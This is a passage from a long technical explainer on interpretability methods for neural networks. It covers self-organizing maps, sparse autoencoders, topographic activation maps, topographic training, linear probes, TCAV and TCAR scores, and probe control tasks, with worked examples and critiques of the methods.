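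The direction of the contrast also needs checking. The paper defines a cell's activation as the distance from its prototype, so the best match has the lowest activation, but it then treats the examples with the highest activation as what the cell represents. If the program uses the distance without reversing it, the tree's "high" examples are the painters least like the cell. Swapping the two groups would reverse the definition without changing the accuracy.

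Filling gaps with 0 can also create misleading rules. The table lists a birth year missing from DBpedia as 0, so the rule "born before 1850" also includes every painter without a recorded birth year. A cell could then seem to represent early painters when it represents painters with sparse entries.

### Sparse autoencoders and the materials test

A map cell represents a typical whole activation vector. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to split each vector into separate features, on the assumption that every neuron takes part in several of them. It is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input. D'Aquin and Klochko made the hidden layer three times as wide as the layer under study, so a layer with 64 neurons would get 192 candidate features, each with an activation between 0 and 1. Training minimises this loss:

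loss = ½‖X − X̂‖² + β Σ KL(ρ‖ρ̂)

The first part is half the squared distance between the activation vector X and its reconstruction X̂. The second part adds up a penalty over all the features. Here ρ is the desired average activation, ρ̂ is the average activation a feature actually has, and β sets how much the penalty counts. KL is the relative entropy again, this time between two on-or-off probabilities:

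KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

D'Aquin and Klochko set ρ to 0.001 and β to 0.01. A feature with an average activation of 0.001 has no penalty. At an average of 0.1, KL is about 0.10, and at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Turning every feature off would nearly eliminate the penalty but make reconstruction impossible, so training has to balance the two by using a few features to describe each input.

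But the penalty depends only on a feature's average activation. Across 70,000 materials, a feature can average 0.001 by being fully on for 70 of them, as intended, or by staying close to 0.001 for all of them. In the second case, the output weights could magnify tiny differences in activation, and the feature would not be usefully sparse. D'Aquin and Klochko report that sparse autoencoders were harder to train well than maps.

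They compared cells, sparse autoencoder features and single neurons in MEGNet, a network that predicts the energy change when a material forms from its elements. The knowledge graph described each material's structure and the properties of its elements. In each of seven layers, they fitted trees of depth 1 and averaged the accuracy of the 16 best trees for each method.

| MEGNet layer, from early to late | Single neurons | Map cells | Sparse autoencoder features |
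|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0, activation | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Block 1, node function | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Block 1, state function | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Block 2, node function | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| Block 2, state function | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Output, first layer | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Output, later layer | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

The averages range from 0.743 to 0.868. Map cells beat single neurons in all seven layers, and they beat sparse autoencoder features in every layer except the last, where the sparse autoencoders were ahead by 0.009.

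Some of the definitions are less informative than their accuracy suggests. In the earliest layer, formation energy per atom was one of the three properties that the trees for map cells used most, and it is also the quantity MEGNet predicts. A tree based on this property shows only that the cell separates materials by the network's target.

### How much accuracy would chance produce?

The program chooses the best question from a long list, and with only 40 examples, some irrelevant property will usually separate the two groups quite well. So 0.743 is weaker evidence than it would be for a single question chosen at random, which would sort about half of the examples correctly.

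Suppose the table has 100 numerical properties, all unrelated to the cell and to each other. With the best threshold, any one of them has about a 1.2% chance of sorting at least 30 of the 40 examples correctly, and there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the 100 will do so. If the program always picks the question with the fewest errors, its average accuracy is about 75% by chance alone.

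Averaging only the best trees raises the chance result further. Each map has 25 cells, and keeping the best 16 would raise it to about 77%. Four of the seven averages for single neurons are below 75%, so they could easily be due to chance. Most of the averages for map cells are well above 77%, which suggests they are not due to chance, but the last layer's 77.9% is too close to 77% to be convincing.

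The true chance level might be lower, because many properties of elements, such as different measures of atomic radius, are nearly duplicates, so 100 of them would offer fewer than 100 independent chances. It might also be higher, because the table may have had more than 100 columns. D'Aquin and Klochko report no baseline with random labels, which would settle the question. One could compute it by shuffling the "high" and "low" labels among the same 40 materials, fitting the trees again, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the selection of the best 16.

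Selection also affects the three methods differently. The narrowest layer has 16 neurons, so all of them count towards its average, but only the best 16 of its 48 sparse autoencoder features do. In a second comparison, d'Aquin and Klochko averaged the best 175 trees for each method over all seven layers. The maps have 175 cells in total, so all their trees were included, while the other methods could leave out their worst. The maps still did about as well as the sparse autoencoders, which is probably better evidence for the maps than the table is.

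Deeper trees can fit chance patterns much more closely. A rough calculation suggests that a tree of depth 3, given the same 100 unrelated numerical properties, would usually sort at least 37 of 40 randomly labelled examples correctly, or 92.5%, which is the accuracy of the socialist realism tree. Painters' properties are mostly yes-or-no categories, which fit noise less easily than numbers do, so the two painter trees may well be better than chance. Their accuracy alone doesn't show this, especially as the two examples were chosen from many cells.

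D'Aquin and Klochko most likely measured the trees' accuracy on the same examples they used to train them. The paper doesn't describe splitting the examples into training and test sets. The reported figures fit an accuracy measured on all 40 examples, since 92.5% is 37 of 40 and 95% is 38 of 40. A single test set of fewer than 40 examples can't give exactly 92.5%. Cross-validation that leaves out each example in turn could give the same figures, but the paper doesn't mention it.

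A better test would fit the tree to the 40 painters as before and then apply it to the next 20 at each end of the ranking. A random sample of all the painters would show whether the definition also works for those in the middle. If the rule is "socialist realism", for instance, one could measure what share of socialist realists fall in the cell and what share of the cell's painters are socialist realists.

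Researchers already use tests of this kind on language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has a language model write a description of a neuron from the texts that activate it most. The model then uses only the description to classify 20 new examples, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't. Over 100 neurons, the average accuracy was 0.565 for an ordinary network and 0.866 for one designed to have few active neurons, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An overfitted description would do badly, because the new examples weren't used to write it.

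Even a description that passes may reflect little of what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with randomised weights, then automatically scored descriptions of the autoencoders' features. The scores were similar for both. A cell's definition and score therefore both need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

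### Maps of transformers in recent work

The DistilBERT study shows that self-organizing maps can work on the layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models. *GENIUS* (2025), a system that sets up physics simulations from written requests, trained a 10 × 10 map on 295 requests to see how varied they were. An OpenAI embedding model had first turned each request into 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the embedding model's final output, so the map can show which requests are similar but not where in a network a concept appears.

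Other recent maps start from sparse autoencoder features. Hussein, Raval and colleagues explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) how to build a feature map of a whole language model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. GPT5-mini described each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and an embedding model turned each description into a vector. A method related to UMAP then arranged the vectors in two dimensions.

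Such a map makes thousands of features much easier to browse, but it arranges them by their descriptions rather than their activations. Two unrelated features will be neighbours if GPT5-mini describes them in similar words, and two nearly identical features may end up far apart if it describes one of them badly. A cluster on this map is a good place to start looking for a concept, but checking whether the network represents its features similarly requires comparing their activation vectors.

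## Laying out neurons as a topographic map

A topographic activation map treats each neuron as a point, whereas most of the maps and clusters described so far treat each input as a point. It places neurons that respond alike near each other, and colours show how active they are for one group of inputs, such as photographs of women. The resulting pictures resemble the maps of brain activity that neuroscientists draw from scalp electrodes. Topographic activation maps make it easy to compare groups by eye, but a clear picture doesn't necessarily mean that the layer represents a concept strongly.

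### Rows and columns

Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and we record their activations for six images of handwritten digits.

| Image | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Second 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| First 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Second 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| First 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the activation vector of one image. A self-organizing map of inputs compares rows, so it would probably put the two images of zeros close together. A topographic activation map compares columns, so it should put neurons A and C next to each other because both respond most to zeros, and B and D next to each other because both respond most to ones.

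A topographic activation map has one point for each neuron in the layer, however many images we use. A coloured patch means that neurons with similar behaviour are unusually active or inactive for the group being shown, whereas a dark patch on a map of inputs means that many examples fall there. The layout is the same for every group, and only the colours change.

### From averages to colours

Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, make these pictures as follows:

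1. Average each neuron's activation over every group of inputs.
2. Subtract the neuron's mean over all the groups.
3. Place neurons with similar results near each other in two dimensions.
4. Spread the neurons out evenly.
5. For each group, colour the neurons red where the result is positive, blue where it is negative and white where it is zero, and blend the colours between neighbours.

The first two steps turn the six images into this table:

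| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −2 | +4 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Krug and colleagues call such a table the neuron activation profile of the layer. Bäuerle and colleagues use a similar term, neural activation patterns, for groups of inputs. The cosine similarity is 0.96 between columns A and C, 1 between B and D, and −0.97 between A and B. On the map for zeros, the side with A and C would be red and the side with B and D blue, and the colours would be swapped on the map for ones.

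The map for sevens would be pale because their averages lie between those of the other two digits. A pale map means that a group is close to the average of the groups compared, so adding or removing a group can change the colours of every map.

White areas are also ambiguous, because a neuron that outputs 9 for every group and a neuron that always outputs 0 both appear white. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, Krug and colleagues found a region that stayed white for every class. They suggest that the network was larger than it needed to be or that some of its neurons never became active. The original activations would show whether the neurons in this region were inactive.

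In convolutional layers, each point represents a whole detector. Krug and colleagues position the detectors using their full output grids, but colour each one by its average over the grid. Two detectors that respond at different places in the image can therefore be far apart on the map even if their colours match for every group.

### Choosing a layout

Krug and colleagues compared eleven layouts. Six of them use a single method:

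| Method | How it places the neurons |
|---|---|
| Self-organizing map | Trains a grid of cells on the columns of the profile and puts each neuron in its best-matching cell |
| Co-activation graph | Links the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons, then pulls linked neurons together |
| PCA | Uses the two directions in which the columns vary most as coordinates |
| t-SNE | Tries to keep each neuron's nearest neighbours close |
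| UMAP | Has the same aim as t-SNE, but calculates the layout differently |
| Particle swarm | Treats neurons as particles, which attract each other if they respond alike and repel each other otherwise, while a separate force spreads them out |

The other five are hybrids. They begin with one of the first five layouts and then use only the spreading force, which ignores activations. For two particles at distance d, this force is

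attraction − repulsion = 1.5 / (d + 1)³ − 15 × e^(−d/2)

The force between two neurons is −13.5 at distance 0, which pushes them strongly apart. It becomes a weak pull at a distance of about 24, so it separates crowded neurons and slowly draws distant ones together. After 1,000 steps, the neurons fill a roughly round area.

The comparison used two small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the ten digits as the groups. One network had a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, and the other had two convolutional layers with 128 detectors each. Krug and colleagues first inspected the layouts by eye and rejected those with gaps or uneven density. Gaps can mislead because the program fills them with colour. In the t-SNE layout, a few highly active neurons next to a gap produced a large red area that made most of the layer look active.

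They then ran the plain particle swarm and the five hybrids 100 times each. A picture that changed little when blurred or shrunk counted as good, because the change is large if neighbouring neurons have different colours. They also counted the separate red and blue regions and measured their size, preferring a few large regions. The count helps detect groups of similar neurons that the layout has split.

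UMAP followed by spreading ranked first on every measure in the convolutional network. In the fully connected network, t-SNE with spreading did about as well on smoothness, but UMAP gave clearly better regions. Krug and colleagues therefore chose UMAP with spreading, although it takes longer to compute than most of the other methods.

The self-organizing map was the only method that split neurons with similar activity into several regions. Krug and colleagues explain that it doesn't penalise similarity between distant positions. With an ordinary neighbourhood function, two corners of the grid can therefore end up with nearly the same prototype.

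The settings probably contributed to this result. Krug and colleagues used a 12 × 12 grid and left MiniSom at its default settings, which include a neighbourhood radius of one cell. With that radius, a cell three steps from the best match is updated only about 1% as strongly as the best match itself, so distant parts of the grid organise almost independently. D'Aquin's maps of inputs used a much larger radius and the Mexican hat, which does push distant cells apart. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this configuration than against self-organizing maps in general.

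### Do the maps reveal what is known to be there?

Krug and colleagues tested the method on planted errors. They took a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. The map for the "trousers" that the network misclassified closely resembled the map for the T-shirts it classified correctly. This resemblance correctly indicated that the images were mislabelled.

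In another test, they labelled 90% of the zeros in the MNIST training data as ones. On correctly labelled test images, the maps for zeros that the network classified correctly were almost the same as the maps for those it got wrong. This result was less conclusive, because a network that can't tell two classes apart produces the same pattern. Sneakers and ankle boots showed this pattern in the clothing data, which had no deliberately introduced errors.

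In a network followed through its first 1,875 training steps, recognisable shapes appeared after about 20 steps and changed little after 500. The layout was based on the network's final state, so the later pictures were bound to look tidier than the early ones. A layout based on an early state would show how much of the growing clarity came from this choice.

### Faces in VGG16

Developers often reuse VGG16, a pretrained image network, as the first part of another system. If VGG16 represents groups of people differently, the new system may inherit those differences. In *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*, Krug, Olson and Stober looked for such differences using FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced across races, genders and ages. They examined layer 6, with 128 detectors, and layer 18, with 512.

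| Grouping | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Each group has its own pattern | Black and Indian look alike, as do East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic; Middle Eastern and White have no clear pattern |
| Gender | Women's and men's maps are near opposites | Near opposites, with clearly stronger colours than random groups |
| Age | Similar maps within ages 0–2, 10–49 and over 50 | Gradual change, with the strongest colours for the youngest and oldest |

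Some of these patterns follow from subtracting the mean. With two groups, a neuron that averages 6 for women and 4 for men has a mean of 5, so it gets +1 for women and −1 for men. The two maps have to be opposites whatever the network has learned. If a detector responds more strongly with age, its response to people of middle age will be close to the mean, and the youngest and oldest groups will stand out.

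Krug and colleagues suggest that Middle Eastern and White faces lack a clear pattern because VGG16 represents them more individually. A simpler explanation is that their average activations are close to the overall mean, as with the sevens in the example. Measuring how much the activation vectors vary within each group could help distinguish the two explanations.

The random groups serve as a control. As on d'Aquin's maps, small groups differ more by chance. If a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 random faces will typically differ from the overall average by about 0.22, and the average of 200 by about 0.07. Krug and colleagues used the same colour scale for the random groups as for the real ones. This is essential because a separate scale would have stretched small chance differences to full red and blue. The real groups had stronger colours and differed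 more from each other, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the control works only if the random groups are as large as the real ones, and the paper doesn't give the group sizes.

The control also can't show why the groups differ, because photographs of two groups may differ in lighting or background as well as in faces. A difference in averages doesn't show that any decision is biased, either. In the earlier paper, Krug and colleagues make this point and recommend using the maps to choose which biases to test for.

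That paper also included maps of layer 6, and the two papers' descriptions of the layer don't quite agree. In the earlier description, the maps for Black and Indian faces already looked particularly similar, and the Latino Hispanic map could be mistaken for that of a random group. In the later description, every group had a specific pattern. The underlying activations may have been much the same, since both papers used VGG16 and FairFace. Calculating the similarity of the groups' rows in the profile would give a measure independent of the viewer and the layout.

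### Why a clear picture isn't a strong concept

To judge the pictures more objectively, the FairFace study used a score called size-weighted convexity. A program finds the coloured regions and divides the length of the tightest convex outline around each one by the region's perimeter. A compact blob gets close to 1, and a ragged shape gets less. The program then multiplies each ratio by the region's share of the map and adds up the results. If one region covers 40% of the map with a convexity of 0.9 and another covers 30% with 0.8, the score is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

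Krug and colleagues chose this score because it best matched their own judgement of nine hand-made maps, and they state that it measures only visual quality. The score barely depends on how strong the colours are, because the program counts a pixel as coloured if the relevant colour channel falls below 240 out of 255. On a plain blue-white-red scale, that includes anything above about 6% of full strength, so a pale region scores as well as a dark one of the same shape.

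The score also depends on the number of detectors. It was generally lower in layer 18 than in layer 6, even though there women and men clearly differed more than random groups did. Krug and colleagues suggest that each of the 512 detectors takes up a smaller part of the map, which makes the regions more ragged.

A concept can be easy to read from a layer and still be almost invisible on the map. If one neuron out of 128 identified women perfectly, it would cover less than 1% of the picture. Averages can also hide a concept carried by a combination of neurons. Suppose neurons A and B are both on for half of the French painters and both off for the other half, while everyone else has only one of them on, split evenly between A and B. Each neuron then averages 0.5 in both groups, so the map is white there, even though the two neurons together distinguish French painters perfectly.

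The opposite error can also occur: smooth patches can appear by chance, because the layout uses the same averages as the colours. Random groups give each neuron a small, meaningless profile, and the layout will put neurons with similar profiles together. One remedy would be to place the neurons using half of the images and colour them using the other half, which should break up patches that came from chance.

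The Euclidean norm of a group's row in the profile is a better measure of how much the group differs from the average. In the digit example, it is √(4² + 2² + 4² + 3²) = 6.7 for zeros and 2.2 for sevens. Like relative entropy, the norm must be compared with its values for random groups of the same size.

### Training a network to have a layout

The maps described so far rearrange the neurons of a finished network without changing what it does. Another approach gives every neuron a fixed position before training, then favours similarity between neighbours during training. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, applied this to a speech network, arranging layers of 256 detectors in 16 × 16 grids. They hoped that each speech sound would activate its own region, but the sound "T", for example, strongly activated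 many regions. They describe the effect on performance as negligible but give no figures.

In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) compared each neuron only with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square during training. They explain that a rule comparing all pairs of neurons explicitly discourages separate clusters of similar neurons, while a rule for immediate neighbours doesn't. The wider rule has a drawback for research, because if training penalises separate clusters, finding a single cluster shows only that the training worked.

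Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model with a rule of this kind, applied within small neighbourhoods. They added a spatial loss to the usual task of predicting the next word:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate, and d lists 1 divided by the distance between them. Suppose three pairs are 1, 2 and 4 steps apart, so d is (1, 0.5, 0.25). If their activations correlate at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.15, the two lists are perfectly correlated and the loss is 0. Reversing the order of the values in r raises the loss to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

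Rathi and colleagues' trained model had clusters of neurons that preferred verbs or nouns. They measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and near 1 when they are very similar. It was 0.48 for their model and 0.11 for an ordinary one. When they blurred the activations to imitate a brain scan, the values rose to 0.81 and 0.60 respectively. Blurring alone made the ordinary network look more clustered than the unblurred topographic one, which is a good reason to be careful with any map that blends neighbouring neurons.

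Other researchers have used different rules to lay out neurons. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) connects neurons in parts of the network only to others nearby. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) rewards each layer for having weights that resemble a blurred copy of themselves. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) puts the vision, hearing and language parts of an existing model on one continuous sheet to make Topo-Omni. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) penalises differences between neighbouring weights in a vision transformer.

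The reported cost in accuracy is usually small:

| Network | Test | Without topography | With topography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topoformer | GLUE (language tasks) | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP (grammar) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (images, sound and text) | 43.70% | 43.78% |
| Ranka and colleagues' transformer | ImageNet-100 (images) | 61.2% | 59.6% |

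The Topoformer figures understate the full loss in performance. Its design allows only one attention head (the component that relates words to each other) per layer, and an ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1. Topo-Omni learned to reproduce the original model's answers during its extra training, which helps explain why its performance didn't drop. The loss also depends on the strength of the rule. In one comparison, Deb and colleagues report a 3% drop on ImageNet, against 6% for an earlier topographic model, but their strongest setting caused a 25% drop.

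The network's activations change as well as its accuracy. Deb and colleagues found that activations varied in fewer independent ways in networks with smoother layouts. A map of such a network may therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary network represents the same concept. Rearranging the existing neurons is safer for auditing a model already in use.

Topographic training could still be worthwhile if it gathered the neurons that matter for a concept into one place. In Topo-Omni, switching off the 10% of vision neurons that responded most selectively to faces reduced face identification almost to zero, while leaving recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose these neurons by their responses rather than their positions, and note that the same kind of test works in networks without a topographic layout.

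Ranka and colleagues compared networks with and without the topographic rule. For each of 20 image classes, they took the 16 neurons that the class activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. In the ordinary network, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random neurons did. With the strongest rule, the ratio was 2.79, although single neurons were no more selective than in the ordinary network.

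But the 16 neurons were barely clustered. Their average distance on the grid was 9.95 steps with the strongest rule and 10.60 without it, compared with 10.62 for neurons chosen at random. The rule may have made these neurons more influential, but most were still scattered across the layer, so someone looking for a single bright patch would have missed them.

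## Training probes layer by layer

A probe trained on labelled examples can detect a concept by combining the activations of the neurons that carry it, even if those neurons are scattered across a layer. Training a probe on every layer shows where the concept is easiest to detect, provided that differences in the scores come from the layers rather than from the probes or the choice of examples.

### The procedure

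Alain and Bengio were among the first to attach simple classifiers to a network's intermediate layers, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers still usually place one probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes for language models. The steps are:

1. Divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. Photographs of the same person should go in the same set, or the probe may score well by recognising the person.
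2. Collect each layer's activation vectors, as for the maps.
3. Train the same kind of probe on each layer. Use the validation set to choose its settings, such as the penalty on large weights.
4. Score each probe on the test set and plot the scores by depth.
5. Add baselines to the plot, such as the score for always guessing the most common answer, the scores of probes on an untrained network, and the score of a probe that gets only the raw input.

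For the painter network, a probe could be trained on the raw input, represented as counts of the words in each biography. If this probe does as well as the probes trained on the network's layers, the network has not made the concept any easier to detect than it was in the text.

It is best to choose the layer on the validation set too. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% in all 12 layers of a network. With 400 test examples, the highest of the 12 test scores would average about 74% if their errors were independent, so reporting that score would overstate the chosen layer's accuracy.

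How probe accuracy changes with depth depends on the concept. Alain and Bengio found that a network's target classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. They attributed this to the requirement that the last layer separate them. This explanation does not apply to concepts outside the training task, which may not become easier to separate. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that probes on image networks recognised colours well in every layer, while their accuracy for objects and people increased in the later layers.

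### How a linear probe works

The most common probe is linear. It gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for the concept's examples and close to 0 for the others. The points where p is 0.5 form a flat boundary, which is a line if the layer has two neurons and a plane if it has three.

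Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first ranges from 0 to 100 with the length of the biography, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. With weights of 0 and 10 and b = −5, the probe outputs a probability of 0.993 for women and 0.007 for men. The women don't form a cluster, because a woman's point is usually closer to men with biographies of similar length than to most other women. Length doesn't affect the probe's output because its weight is 0, but it does affect the distance between activation vectors, which includes every neuron.

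### Concept activation vectors

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space along which the concept becomes more likely. Kim and colleagues call this direction a concept activation vector. To find the vector for stripes, they train a linear classifier to tell pictures of striped things from random pictures.

They then calculate whether a small step in this direction would increase the network's output for a class, such as "zebra". For one input, the sensitivity is

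S = g · v

where v is the concept activation vector, scaled to a length of 1, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the output rises as each neuron's activation increases. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, −1), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely. If g is (−1, 0.5), S is −0.2 and the step makes it less likely.

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's inputs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.7.

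Kim and colleagues applied this method to two standard image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, stripes were relevant to the class "zebra". The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had never been given gender labels.

They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check its scores another way. They trained four networks on photographs with captions and varied how often the captions were wrong. To see whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. For example, all four networks relied more on the picture to recognise taxis, but which they relied on more for cucumbers varied between networks.

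The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the output by a tiny amount for every input still gets the maximum score of 1. In a layer that feeds directly into a linear output, g is the same for every input, so a single concept activation vector can only score 0 or 1. This probably applies to the painter network's last layer before the output.

Even a random set of pictures produces a concept activation vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. With so many runs, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would pass the test.

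Repetition doesn't correct a bias in the concept's own examples either. If most of the photographs of women showed them in kitchens, all 500 vectors would point partly towards kitchens, and a link between women and aprons would look consistent.

The TCAV score still comes closer than a probe's accuracy to measuring whether the network uses a concept, because it takes account of the rest of the network. But it only reflects the calculated effect of a very small change in the layer's activations, so it doesn't replace an intervention.

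### Concept activation regions

A single direction can't capture every concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. No straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones, though a line can cut off any one corner. If the classes are equally large, a linear probe for stripes can't be more than 75% accurate, even though striped and plain animals don't overlap in the layer.

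Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, where examples of the concept are denser than other examples. They define the density at a point h as

density(h) = average closeness to the concept's examples − average closeness to the others

Closeness is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. If the square has sides of length 1 and closeness is e^(−distance²), the density at the tigers' corner is (1 + 0.14) / 2 − 0.37 = 0.20. At the lions' corner it is −0.20, so the region includes the tigers and zebras but not the lions and cows. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar find the boundary with a support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries and uses only some of the examples to define them. Bíla and Farkaš used the same kind of region for handwritten digits.

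Crabbé and van der Schaar trained probes with flat and curved boundaries on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. On new examples, the curved boundaries were considerably more accurate than the flat ones, especially in the later layers. The researchers explain that the earlier layers have more dimensions, which makes it easier to separate examples with a flat boundary.

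Layers differ in their number of dimensions, which affects any comparison between their probes. A flat boundary in 399 dimensions can separate 400 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. The first stage of ResNet18 has 200,704 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit random labels for all of the roughly 23,000 faces in UTKFace. Only scores on new examples are meaningful, and even these can vary with the number of dimensions. Reducing every layer to the same number of dimensions before training the probes would make the comparison fairer.

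Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlations with the share of the class that has the concept according to human labels were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for the three networks, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores.

The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates that same share, while TCAV measures whether the output responds to the concept. If all the cows in a dataset stood on grass and the network ignored the grass, TCAR should be close to 1 for grass and cows, but that wouldn't make the TCAV score wrong. Calculating TCAR doesn't involve the later layers, so it can't show whether they use the concept.

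### Why a good score can mislead

A probe may compute a concept that the layer itself doesn't represent. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it. Probes on its last hidden layer then recognised the grade of the cancer with 90 to 100% accuracy, although the grade wasn't among the network's inputs. They conclude that the network had learned the grading system. But the inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade, so the probes could have done the calculation if the layer merely passed the scores on. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy came from the network's training.

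The label may also correlate with another property. Suppose 90% of French painters have work in a major museum, compared with 50% of other painters. In a test set with equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only museum status will be right 70% of the time. The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that a probe trained to tell politicians' names from other people's may detect anything political, while one trained to tell them from random words may detect any person.

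Accuracy is almost useless for rare concepts. Only 151 of about 23,800 painters are French, so a probe that always answers "not French" is 99.4% accurate. Balancing the test set fixes this but can hide how many of the probe's picks are wrong. A probe that detects 90% of the French painters and wrongly picks out 5% of the others is 92.5% accurate on a balanced set. Among all the painters, it would pick out about 1,320 people, only 136 of them French. The AUC doesn't depend on class balance, but anyone using the probe to find French painters also needs to know its precision.

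Finally, probes may score so highly on every layer that no layer stands out. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in ELMo, an older language model. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% in the first layer and 97.31% in the second. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the second layer scored higher.

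### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

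| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is only 0.1 points better on the real labels, but far better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the probed layer represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

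Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive about whether the property is present, because the probe may or may not have relied on memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on random labels may depend on the layer as well as the probe. A layer that preserves the identity of each word makes the control task easy. The table supports this, since the same linear probe scores 71.2% on random labels in the first layer and 65.2% in the second.

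*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same kind of control for parts of speech, but it must be adapted carefully for painters. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a simpler control that shuffles the labels ten times. If each biography appears only once, a probe can't predict its shuffled label from the other biographies, however well it memorises, so the control measures only the score from guessing. Hewitt and Liang's version is more demanding because words from the training data recur in the test data. For painters, one could give each home town a random label and apply it to everyone from that town.

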